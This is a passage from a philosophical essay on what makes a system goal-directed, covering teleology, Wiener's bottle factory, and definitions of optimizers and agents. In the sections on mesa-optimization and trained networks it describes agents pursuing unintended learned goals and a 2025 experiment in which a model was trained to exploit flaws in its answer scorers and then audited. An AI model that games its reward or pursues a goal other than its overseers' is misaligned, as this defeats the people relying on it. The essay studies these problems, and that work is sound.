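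Wright's account gives a good test for what the goal is, but a less satisfying answer about whose it is. The torpedo's goal depends on what its engineers wanted, and the bacterium's on what happened to its ancestors. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, therefore conclude that on evolutionary accounts the goal belongs to the lineage rather than the organism. They object that natural selection can work only on organisms that already stay alive, and argue that an account of purpose should start with how a single organism does that.

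### A system whose goal is itself

Mossio and Bich use the term "constraints" for structures that steer a process without being used up in it, as blood vessels steer the flow of blood and enzymes steer chemical reactions. In an organism, the constraints keep one another in existence, as when vessels carry blood to the cells that repair the vessels. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence "closure". A machine does not have it, since a computer's parts stay intact when someone takes it apart.

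An organism's activity therefore helps to maintain the conditions under which the organism can exist, and Mossio and Bich identify these conditions with its goal. A knife, by contrast, gets its goal of cutting from its maker or user. Mossio and Bich call the organism's purpose intrinsic and the knife's extrinsic, a distinction that Nahas traces to Aristotle and Kant.

They think the 1943 definition misses the distinction between serving a purpose and having one. On their reading, it takes the goal of a feedback mechanism to be the range within which the mechanism keeps some variable, wherever that range came from. A refrigerator and a mammal both regulate their internal temperature by feedback, but only the mammal depends on the result. The refrigerator stays at 4 degrees because a customer wants cold milk, while the mammal stays at about 37 degrees because it would die otherwise.

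On this view the thermostat's goal is not its own, because a warm room does nothing to rebuild a thermostat. The torpedo is an even clearer case, since reaching its goal destroys it. The bacterium does have a goal of its own, because the sugar it reaches supplies the energy to replace its membrane, sensors and the motors that carried it there. Some organizational theorists have since come to think that building one's own parts is too narrow a basis for goals, and have added the ability to regulate one's own activity. This addition suits the bacterium, because its steering does not itself build any of its parts.

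Mossio and Bich have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the weather. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds springs and rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lakes give rise to clouds, so each stage helps maintain the others. They answer that the water only passes from one form to the next, and that outside conditions are enough to determine what it does. The candle flame is harder for them, and they leave open whether such self-organizing systems have a minimal version of what organisms have. Sachs distinguishes the two because a cell takes over some of the conditions it depends on, while a pattern of currents in a heated pan does not control the burner. The cell maintains its membrane and finds its own sources of energy. But a flame also helps supply its own fuel by melting its wax, and Sachs concedes in a note that it isn't entirely clear why additional constraints should make the difference.

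*On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) objects that autocatalytic reactions, in which a product speeds up the reaction that makes it, sustain themselves, yet nobody thinks they have purposes. Two molecules that each help to assemble the other seem to meet the definition of closure, and in 2009 Gerald Joyce's laboratory made such a pair out of RNA. Mossio and Bich expect that anything with closure will be alive or "at the edge" of biology, and they could place the RNA there. That is defensible, but having a goal of one's own then amounts to much less than the concern that Jonas had in mind. The article also objects that these theories fail to supply norms, which would make one outcome a success and another a failure. Mossio and Bich do offer a norm, by which a part fails when it stops contributing to the organism's upkeep, but they do not explain why upkeep should matter to a system that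 feels nothing.

Jonas's pilot poses the opposite problem. He was supposed to be the clear case of someone with a purpose, but if he steers all the way to the ship, he dies, so his purpose works against his own upkeep. The Japanese navy built piloted torpedoes of this kind, the Kaiten, in 1944. A salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies is a milder case. Nahas counts action among the problems for organizational theories, and proposes that an organism's many goals fit together as a way of life, which can include dying after spawning. That accounts for the salmon, but for the pilot it seems more natural to say that his self-maintaining body made him able to have purposes without determining what they are.

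### The purpose put into the machine

Wright, Jonas, and Mossio and Bich would all trace the torpedo's goal to the people who built it. Wiener came to worry about machines that pursue the goal people gave them but defeat the purpose those people had in giving it. In a December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he described a bottle factory with a program that maximizes output. The factory works perfectly, but its owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener's more serious example was a machine that learns from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war the country does not survive.

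Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

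Wiener argues that an off switch may not be enough to control a fast machine, because its owner may not know in time that he should use it. He draws on his old interest in patients who cannot feel their limbs. Such a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand, because he does not know what position he is in. The owner is likewise part of a feedback loop, and the information he needs may arrive too late for him to act on it.

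The problem is worse when a machine can learn. Wiener's example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, which chose moves by weighting factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, and adjusted the weights based on which ones went with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat Samuel. Wiener had already written in 1949, in a passage that Vice quotes, that each degree of independence people give such a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he compared Samuel's position to God's in the Book of Job, where the Devil, himself one of God's creatures, plays against his maker. Wiener thought a creator could lose such a game. The Marginalian (2019) quotes a passage from the same book about handing decisions to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine", where people must ask the right questions in advance.

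Jonas could reply that the bottle factory is just a bad instrument, like a blunt knife, and nobody credits a blunt knife with purposes. But unlike the knife, the factory works toward something other than what its owner wanted. If it runs short of sand, a good enough program will order more, and if one furnace breaks down, it will send the work to another. To predict what the factory will do next, the owner needs to know what he told it to maximize, not what he hoped for. Rosenblueth and Wiener's claim that a machine can have a goal distinct from its designer's purposes is more useful here than it was for the torpedo, because the factory's goal explains what it does even though nobody wants that goal met.

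Nobody chose the weights in Samuel's checkers program. They are there because they led to wins, which is Wright's condition for having a function. Wiener called natural selection a kind of learning by the species. If selection gives a bacterium goals that nobody intended, it is hard to see why Wright should deny the same of a program's learned habits, although Samuel did decide that winning was what counted. Mossio and Bich can deny it because winning at checkers does not maintain the program. Even if Samuel had deleted every version that lost, he would have been the one keeping the others running.

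Wiener thought the difficulty resembled a problem with slavery other than its cruelty. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and nobody can be completely both. He supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must have ended up directing their owners. Such a slave, like Jonas's pilot, has purposes in the fullest sense and may disobey because he wants something else. The bottle factory can ruin its owner without wanting anything, if he describes his wishes badly and finds out too late.

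## Do definitions of an optimizer repeat the 1943 definition?

Wiener's bottle factory is an early example of what AI researchers now call an optimizer, a system that pushes the world toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. Several researchers have tried to define the word exactly, because a powerful optimizer with the wrong standard could do great harm. Some consider only the outcomes a system brings about, much as Rosenblueth and Wiener's rule required, while others consider what goes on inside the system, as Ducasse thought one must.

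### From cybernetics to AI

The second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook, cites the 1943 paper as a challenge to behaviorist orthodoxy that traced purposive behavior to a mechanism that minimizes error. The challenge was narrower than this suggests, since Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow studied behavior from outside, as behaviorists did, and differed only in keeping the concept of purpose. The textbook adds that modern control theory designs systems to maximize an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system performs over time. This roughly matches Russell and Norvig's view of AI.

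Reducing an error is a special case of raising a score. Suppose the score of a room is minus the square of its distance from 20 degrees. A room at 18 scores −4 and a room at 20 scores 0, so a thermostat that closes the gap also reaches the highest score. But a factory that aims to make as many bottles as possible has no final state from which to measure an error, so the 1943 definition of teleological behavior does not fit it. Cyberneticians later widened the idea of a goal. On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn allow a goal to be a set of acceptable states, or a function that ranks states, in which case control becomes continuing optimization.

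The textbook's preface lists its credit to control theory among the changes since the first edition of 1995. Russell and Norvig also explain why AI and control theory separated. Control theory relied on calculus and matrix algebra, which suit systems with a fixed set of continuous variables, and exact analysis usually works only for linear systems. AI's founders turned to logic and computation partly to escape these limits and work on problems such as language and planning.

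One of the first programs to come out of this turn nevertheless worked by reducing differences. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, and *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented it at the end of that year. The program compares descriptions of the present situation and the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that tends to reduce that kind of difference. If it cannot yet apply the operation, making that possible becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon's example is a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car won't start because the battery is dead. A repair shop can replace the battery, so he has to get in touch with the shop.

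The General Problem Solver clearly resembles a homing torpedo, but the torpedo senses a single error and reduces it by a fixed rule. The General Problem Solver tries operations on descriptions in its memory and gives up on those that make no progress. It can also leave the original difference alone for a while, as the father does when he phones the shop, since the call brings the boy no closer to school.

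Simon knew feedback theory, having published a paper in 1952 that applied the theory of servomechanisms to controlling factory production. That makes some influence likely, but it doesn't show that the program came from cybernetics. The abstract of *Steps toward the synthetic method*, however, treats Newell and Simon's psychology and the cyberneticist Donald MacKay's account of self-organizing systems as two separate theories. Asaro goes further in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, writing that the goal-directed search in Ashby's homeostat became central to AI. The homeostat did search by trying random settings until one kept it stable, but a shared method is weak evidence that AI programmers copied it.

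### Yudkowsky's measure

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure of how much optimization has taken place. Given a ranking of the possible outcomes, the measure is based on how often chance would produce an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a system reaches the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, so a random draw would match the system 4 times in 1,024, or once in 256. The measure is the base-two logarithm of 256:

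log₂(1024 ÷ 4) = 8 bits.

Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. The best outcome would score 10 bits, and one halfway down the ranking would score 1.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, makes this explicit by including a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action. Suppose a marble in a bowl with 1,024 possible resting spots stops on one of the lowest four. It has achieved at least 8 bits of optimisation if the baseline makes every spot equally likely, but none if the baseline includes gravity, because the marble was bound to end up there.

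The measure also does not account for effort, as one reader of Yudkowsky's post complained. A person with no skill who makes 256 random draws and keeps the best has about a 63 percent chance of scoring at least 8 bits.

A more serious problem is where the ranking comes from. Mace pointed out in 1935 that one can pick any actual result as the end of a process, and one can likewise always invent a ranking that puts the actual outcome at the top. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin flipped 30 times with a random-looking result. There are about a billion possible sequences, so a mind that wanted exactly this one would have exerted 30 bits of optimization. How do we know there was no such mind?

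Yudkowsky argues that a claim about what a mind wants should let us describe events more briefly. Specifying the wanted sequence of coin flips takes 30 bits, and knowing it saves 30 bits when we report the flips, so assuming a mind doesn't shorten the description. If the coin lands heads every time, "it wants heads" does shorten the report, but so does "it always lands heads", without mentioning wants. He therefore also requires that no better description leaves out optimization. He thinks it is useful to talk about optimization when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps leading to it. For example, a chess player can expect a grandmaster to beat him without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play.

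Yudkowsky presents these conditions as a guide to when to take the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. They answer the question, left open by Rosenblueth and colleagues, of when it is right to interpret behavior as directed to a goal. They rule out the marble, because "it rolls downhill" is already a short and accurate description. They also help with Scheffler's cat, because the hypothesis that the cat is waiting for a mouse has to predict its behavior better than the hypothesis that it is waiting for cream.

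Under a definition like Yudkowsky's, whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being as we predict the moving parts of a machine, with no need to mention goals. This dependence on the observer is acceptable if we are asking which description to use, but not if we are asking what the system is doing. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) that such a definition fails for anyone who has a program's source code and can work out its behavior mechanically. He wanted a definition that would let such a person discover that the program was an optimizer before running it.

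### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, drops both the ranking and the observer's need for a short description. Alex Flint defines an optimizing system, which includes whatever is doing the optimizing as well as whatever it acts on, by three features:

1. There is a target set, a small collection of configurations toward which the system tends to move.
2. There is a basin of attraction, a larger collection of configurations from which it does so.
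3. The system still tends toward the same target set when something disturbs it on the way.

A building site qualifies if it includes the builders, their food and the blueprint. The target set contains the arrangements of material that match the blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day.

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x, then repeatedly calculates the slope of (x² − 2)², which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves x a little way downhill. If each move is 0.05 times the slope, a guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. Changing the guess to 1.7 while the program is running does no lasting harm, since the next values are 1.40 and 1.41. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

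Near the answer, the program works like the pursuer that removes a fraction k of its error at each step. The slope is about 16 times the error, so a step size of 0.05 gives k = 0.8, and any step size above 0.125 pushes k past 2 and makes the guesses swing away from the answer. The program uses only the slope at its present guess. It is not given the square root of 2 and receives no signal from it. A system can therefore correct itself toward a goal that sends no signals, provided it has some standard that the goal satisfies.

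The program does not reach its target from every starting number, though Flint thinks it does. A small negative guess leads to −1.41, the other square root, and a guess of exactly 0 never moves because the slope there is zero. His definition still holds with this smaller basin.

Flint does not mention cybernetics in the essay, although he briefly uses a heat regulator as an example. He relates his definition to Yudkowsky's and to the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which the target set is an attractor. His definition therefore resembles the 1943 one but is not evidently derived from it. The table shows how closely the two match.

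| | Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow | Flint |
|---|---|---|
| What to study | An object and its exchanges with its surroundings | A closed system that includes both |
| Where it is heading | A final condition, in "definite correlation" with another object or event | Any set of configurations that is small compared with the basin |
| How to tell | An observer may interpret the behavior as directed there | The system tends to go there from many starting points, despite disturbances |
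| Source of energy | The object itself, if its behavior is purposeful | Any |
| Mechanism | Negative feedback, if its behavior is teleological | Any |

Flint's main improvement is a practical way to tell whether a system is an optimizer, since one can disturb it, for example by knocking down a wall, and see whether it still reaches the target. The test is not new, because Flint's definition resembles Nagel's. Reaching the target from anywhere in the basin is what Nagel called plasticity, and returning to it after a disturbance is what he called persistence. Flint leaves out Nagel's requirement that the variables be independent.

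It therefore includes the marble, and Flint accepts this. His version of the marble is a ball in a valley, which he says exhibits a weak degree of optimization. The ball would stop short of the bottom if it became a cube or if a barrier blocked its way. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint thinks the two cases differ only in degree, much as McShea and Babcock think goal-directedness comes in degrees.

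Flint excludes a satellite for lack of persistence, the same reason that ruled out Jonas's planet. Later in the essay, he contradicts this by giving a satellite as an example of a system that loops stably within its target set. He excludes the bottle cap because a water molecule outside the bottle does not tend to go back in.

Jonas had also argued that if final states are goals, everything aims at maximum entropy. Flint answers this better than the 1943 paper did. Almost all possible configurations of the universe are already close to maximum entropy, so the target set of maximum-entropy states is nearly as large as the basin of attraction, and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

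### Who chooses the target?

The result of Flint's test still depends on how one describes the system, a choice he does not discuss enough. He excludes a billiard table because moving one ball changes where all the others come to rest. But friction will stop the balls whatever anyone does to them. If the target set is "every ball at rest", which describes the balls by their speeds rather than their positions, the table reaches it from any starting position and after any disturbance, so it qualifies as an optimizer.

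The laws of mechanics make the difficulty worse, because two different states of a closed system never become the same state. A description that tracks every atom therefore never has many states shrinking to a few. When a marble comes to rest in a bowl, its energy passes into the bowl's atoms. Their motion still depends on where the marble started, but in a form too scrambled to recover. The target set is small only if one counts the marble's position and ignores the heat.

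Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon that flies off into space. Nobody cares about the photon, so the change is an improvement by people's preferences. A definition that leaves out preferences needs some other reason for choosing which variables matter. Flint's test therefore still needs an observer, as the 1943 definition did, but only to choose the variables, and the rest of the test is objective.

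Flint also proposes a measure that separates the marble from most of the interesting cases. He calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target and leave it just as good at reaching the new one. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot send its ball to the top of the valley, but no microscopic change to a valley will make a ball roll somewhere else. A thermostat is retargetable too, since a small turn of its dial is enough. A tree is in between, because changing its target would require changing the genes in all its cells.

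Retargetability comes close to the requirement for a setting that could have been different while the surroundings stayed the same, but it isn't sufficient for a goal. Suppose a chute collects marbles from a wide funnel and has a tiny latch that sends them to the left or right bin. Flipping the latch retargets the chute completely, but the chute has no goal of getting marbles into the left bin, just as the bowl has no goal of getting its marble to the bottom. This example does not refute Flint, because he uses retargetability only to compare optimizing systems.

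A review posted with the essay objects that the definition leaves out learning. It also complains that the definition would put pandemics and runaway global warming in the same class as dangerous AI, although they call for very different remedies. Flint can reply that he was defining optimization, not danger, but the complaint is fair if the definition is meant to tell AI researchers what to look for.

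### The bottle cap and the search inside

Filan's bottle cap is a counterexample to a simpler kind of definition, on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that it is higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. A cap keeps water in a bottle far better than no cap or a loose one, so on this definition it optimizes the amount of water inside. Filan, who credits the example largely to Abram Demski, considers this absurd because the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed for the job.

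He admits that Yudkowsky's extra conditions exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is the simpler description. His second example, his liver, is too complicated to exclude with such a short description. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, so it keeps his bank balance much higher than it would otherwise be, yet it isn't optimizing his bank balance. The 1943 paper could exclude the cap as passive, but a liver is active, and the words "final condition" don't rule out a high bank balance.

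Flint refuses to answer the question about the liver. He says the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This avoids the absurd result but doesn't much help an engineer who wants to know which part of a machine to worry about.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the simple definition also leaves out real optimizers. He adapts thought experiments about people who act freely although they could not have done otherwise. The same argument applies to a homing torpedo. If a second torpedo follows it and will strike only if the first misses, the ship sinks either way. The first torpedo then makes no difference to the outcome, but it steers exactly as it would alone.

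In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues concluded from the bottle cap that whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works inside. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within it. The cap was optimized by a person who searched through possible designs, but it runs no search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues use "purpose" for what a system is optimized to do and "goal" for what it optimizes for. This is close to Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one, except that Jonas required a system to be alive to have a purpose.

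Hubinger and colleagues had a practical reason for drawing the line there. A training procedure adjusts a neural network's many numerical weights until the network scores well on an objective that programmers chose. The procedure is an optimizer, and it may produce a network that is also an optimizer but has a different objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of *meta*. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, although people pursue many other things and sometimes decide not to have children.

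In their simplest example, a programmer trains an agent to find the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. During training, an agent that seeks doors behaves the same as one that seeks red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may skillfully pursue the wrong thing. This is the same problem as Scheffler's cat, because the training behavior fits two goals equally well. On the internal definition, the agent already had a definite goal during training, namely whichever objective it used to choose its route.

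Hubinger and colleagues also show why behavior alone is a poor guide to whether a system is an optimizer. Any system's behavior, even a brick's, maximizes some objective, such as one that gives 1 for doing what the system does and 0 for anything else. They call the objective that fits a system's behavior its behavioral objective, and they do not treat having one as evidence of optimization.

### What the internal definition leaves out

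A definition that requires search excludes the marble, the stopped clock and the torpedo on a rope. It also handles absent goals well, since a program can search for a proof that does not exist. But it excludes the homing torpedo and the thermostat too, because each applies a fixed rule to its present error without considering alternatives. If purpose required search, the homing torpedo would not be purposive, although "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" used it as its model of purpose. Perry would have been right to refuse to call a thermostat purposive.

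The requirement that an optimizer must search may be too strict. A program can find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 10 by halving the 6, which gives x = 3, the best of infinitely many options, without trying any other value. Two chess programs might also choose the same moves, one by searching ahead and the other by looking up answers that an earlier search stored in a table. Only the first is an optimizer on this definition. Rosenblueth and Wiener would have asked, as they did about the car and its driver, what important difference this makes. The best answer is that only the searching program can still play in a position missing from the table, so the internal difference affects behavior in new circumstances.

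Searching may not be enough, either. The root-finding program searches for a number that scores well, but it does not act on anything outside its own memory. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they are worried about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

Their definition also leaves open the old question of what a representation is about. An objective inside a network might accept something its programmers never meant, just as the alchemist's test for the stone might. Finding the formula that scores the plans would not settle whether it represents doors, red doors, or whatever tends to look like a door to that network's sensors.

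Applying the definition requires a way to recognize a search inside a trained network. In a later review of his own essay, Filan wrote that he did not yet know of a definition that would let people tell from a system's mechanism whether it was an optimizer.

### Looking for plans in trained networks

Researchers have since made progress without such a definition. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network's designers had not built in any planning procedure. From its internal activity, Bush and colleagues could read the routes along which it was going to push the boxes, and they could watch it extend those routes and replace ones that would not work. They could also steer the network's moves by altering the activity to represent a different route, which is strong evidence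 of a search.

The same year, researchers at Anthropic found a simpler kind of planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, its internal activity already represented words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The network held candidate words and worked toward one of them, though choosing between a few rhymes is a very small search.

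Both experiments are better evidence for plans than for an explicitly represented objective. The Sokoban network's routes lead the boxes to the marked squares, but the experiments could succeed without finding a formula that scores each route, and the network may just have learned steps that build good routes. If so, it meets only half of Hubinger and colleagues' definition but still works out new ways of reaching an end, as they feared an optimizer would. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer raise the same difficulty. A reader can see such a model propose an approach, reject it and try another, but the text need not contain the standard by which the model judged them.

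In another Anthropic experiment of 2025, which looked for an objective directly, researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the programs that score its answers. They then asked four teams, who had not been told this, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and they succeeded by searching the data, questioning the model and studying its internal activity. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. An outside observer with enough time might have done better, but the result favors having access to the weights and training data. It also shows that investigators can identify what a network is aiming at without first locating an objective function in it.

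## Do definitions of an agent escape the old objections?

Other AI researchers define an agent by what it does or would do, which avoids the problem of recognizing a search inside a network. For them, an agent is roughly a system whose behavior we can explain by goals it acts on. They therefore have to deal with the weakest phrase in the 1943 definition by Rosenblueth and colleagues, which calls behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal.

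### Interpretations that predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to tell good interpretations from idle ones. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. People take the intentional stance when they play chess against a computer, because they cannot work out its next move from its circuits.

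For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behavior reliably and in detail. Saying that a clock which stopped at eleven had been aiming for eleven predicts nothing, because we learn the hour only when the clock stops.

Dennett also replied to the objection that a powerful enough mind could predict people without mentioning goals. He thought such a mind would miss a real pattern. It might foresee every finger movement a stockbroker makes to place an order by telephone, yet not notice that he would have bought the same shares by letter if the telephone had been out of order.

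### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer compares the hypothesis that a system is a device, in which some rule connects inputs to outputs, with the hypothesis that it is an agent, which chooses the outputs that best serve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer starts by giving both hypotheses equal probability, works out how probable each one makes the observed behavior, and revises the odds accordingly by Bayes' rule.

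In the most general version, every additional bit needed to describe a rule or a goal halves its starting probability. A falling stone counts as a device because "it wants to reach the ground" leaves its curved path unexplained, while Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is an enormous list of numbers when described as a device, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short description that predicts a great deal. The network therefore counts as an agent here, although the internal-search definition would exclude it because it can play well without searching.

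Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The triangle can be described as a device that reacts only to its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, or as an agent that heads for one of the balloons.

| What the triangle did | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
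| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 900 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon still strongly suggests an agent, because a simple reactive rule would hardly ever reach the balloon. When the triangle followed the walls, the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicted its path better than any of the four goals did, even though an observer could have said that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls.

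The calculation also makes the multiple-goals problem manageable. On one run the triangle entered a corridor that led toward several balloons, and the probabilities stayed divided among them until it took a turn that made sense for only one of them. On the same run it set off toward one balloon and ended at another. The observer's model allowed for rare changes of goal, so it still classed the triangle as an agent. Without that allowance, the device hypothesis fitted better. The calculation can therefore handle Tugby's cat, which abandons the mouse for salmon, because a change of goal makes the agent hypothesis only a little less probable.

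But the observer had to supply the list of four goals, and the square next to each balloon was not on it. The general version avoids this by including every goal that a computer program can specify. However, a sufficiently powerful device can contain a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding that program. Because the program has a fixed length, the odds in favor of "agent" can never rise above a fixed limit, however long anyone watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for the computing time they need. This could make everything look like an agent, so they suggest penalizing agents too. Because it needs these adjustments, the method is better at comparing systems than at settling a borderline case.

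### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, the method might class it as an agent trying to stop the water. The example is weak, because "it stays where it is" describes the rock even more simply. But the general objection is sound, since a system can do the best thing by accident and its record may not show that it was an accident.

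In their own definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it turns information into action, if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would charge different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three, which can go left or right across ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent, so going right gets the cheese with probability

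0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75 percent of the time, these two numbers would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would go left.

The same kind of experiment separates a goal from a means. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it wanted to reach the right-hand square only to get the cheese. A cat that catches a mouse also arrives at a particular floorboard, but if the cat loses interest in that floorboard when mice stop appearing there, the floorboard was not its goal.

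Kenton and colleagues use their definition to ask whether a system that recommends online content is trying to change its users' opinions or changes them only as a side effect. An earlier analysis had judged one design safe because the system maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not the actual clicks. But engineers usually build such a model from past users' behavior. If people's opinions responded differently to what they saw, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. By this test, the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way. The test also gives a usable answer to Taylor's question of what makes hitting the ship a torpedo's goal and the fragments on the seabed a side effect.

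The torpedo by itself does not qualify as an agent. If someone crosses the wires to its rudder, every command turns it the wrong way, and it steers away from the ship until its fuel runs out. Following a ship that turns does not count as adapting its policy, because the torpedo is applying the same rule to new information. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room is not an agent by itself either. They add that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. By the same reasoning, the torpedo together with its engineers is an agent.

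Hans Jonas would have agreed that the torpedo has no purpose apart from the people who made it. The test also separates his pilot from the relay that replaces him, because a pilot who found the rudder reversed would push it the other way and the relay would not. But Jonas appealed to the needs of a living body, which play no part in this definition. A torpedo that tried out its rudder after launch and relearned how to steer would meet the new definition but still have no needs. A bacterium would presumably pass Jonas's test, since it has needs, but fail the new one, because it would keep swimming toward a chemical that no longer fed it, and only its descendants might evolve to stop.

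The definition is much closer to Ralph Barton Perry's, which also excluded the thermostat because it follows a fixed rule. Ashby's homeostat would qualify, because if one of its connections were reversed, it would try new settings until its magnets were centered again.

Including the creation process makes the definition broad. A bottle cap together with its designer also counts as an agent, so the addition explains where a goal came from, as Larry Wright's account did, without showing that the product has one. The addition matters more for AI systems that learn by trial and error. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent. The finished network, whose weights no longer change, generally does not count. Training may also produce a goal that nobody intended, unlike the torpedo's goal, which its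 engineers chose.

The formal procedure for finding agents also relies on strong assumptions. One is that every agent chooses its best policy in every situation, so the procedure could miss a person who is clumsy or set in his ways.

### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found a more basic fault in the procedure. It treats some variables as "mechanisms", which stand for rules rather than events, but it doesn't specify which variables these are. One can draw the mouse's situation with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure identifies an agent in only one of the drawings. They also wanted to measure goal-directedness by degree instead of giving a yes or no answer.

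Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, applies Dennett's idea to a particular goal. It measures how much better than random guessing we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal. This assumption yields predictions only once we specify how competent the system is. For each average level of success the system could achieve, they therefore take the most random (maximum entropy) behavior that achieves it, because this adds no further assumptions. The score comes from whichever level gives the best predictions.

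Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two options, one better than the other by the same amount each time, and picks the better one with probability p. The best prediction is then simply that it does so with probability p, and its score per choice, in bits, is

p × log₂(2p) + (1 − p) × log₂(2(1 − p)).

A system that always picks the better option scores 1 bit, one that picks it 90 percent of the time scores 0.53 bits, and one that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so 1 bit is 0.69 in their units. They calculate a score of 0.19, or 0.28 bits, for a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time.

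A system that always picks the worse option also scores 1 bit. This makes some sense, because failing every time is unlikely to happen by chance. A pupil who gets every true-or-false question wrong probably knows the answers. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative.

In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. Widening the region from one square to four cut the score from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger region is easier to reach by luck. But when an algorithm searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behavior, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it appeared to want only those. This is a precise form of Scheffler's difficulty, since the behavior fits both the broad goal and a narrow one, and the narrow one scores higher even though the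 agent was rewarded for reaching any square in the region.

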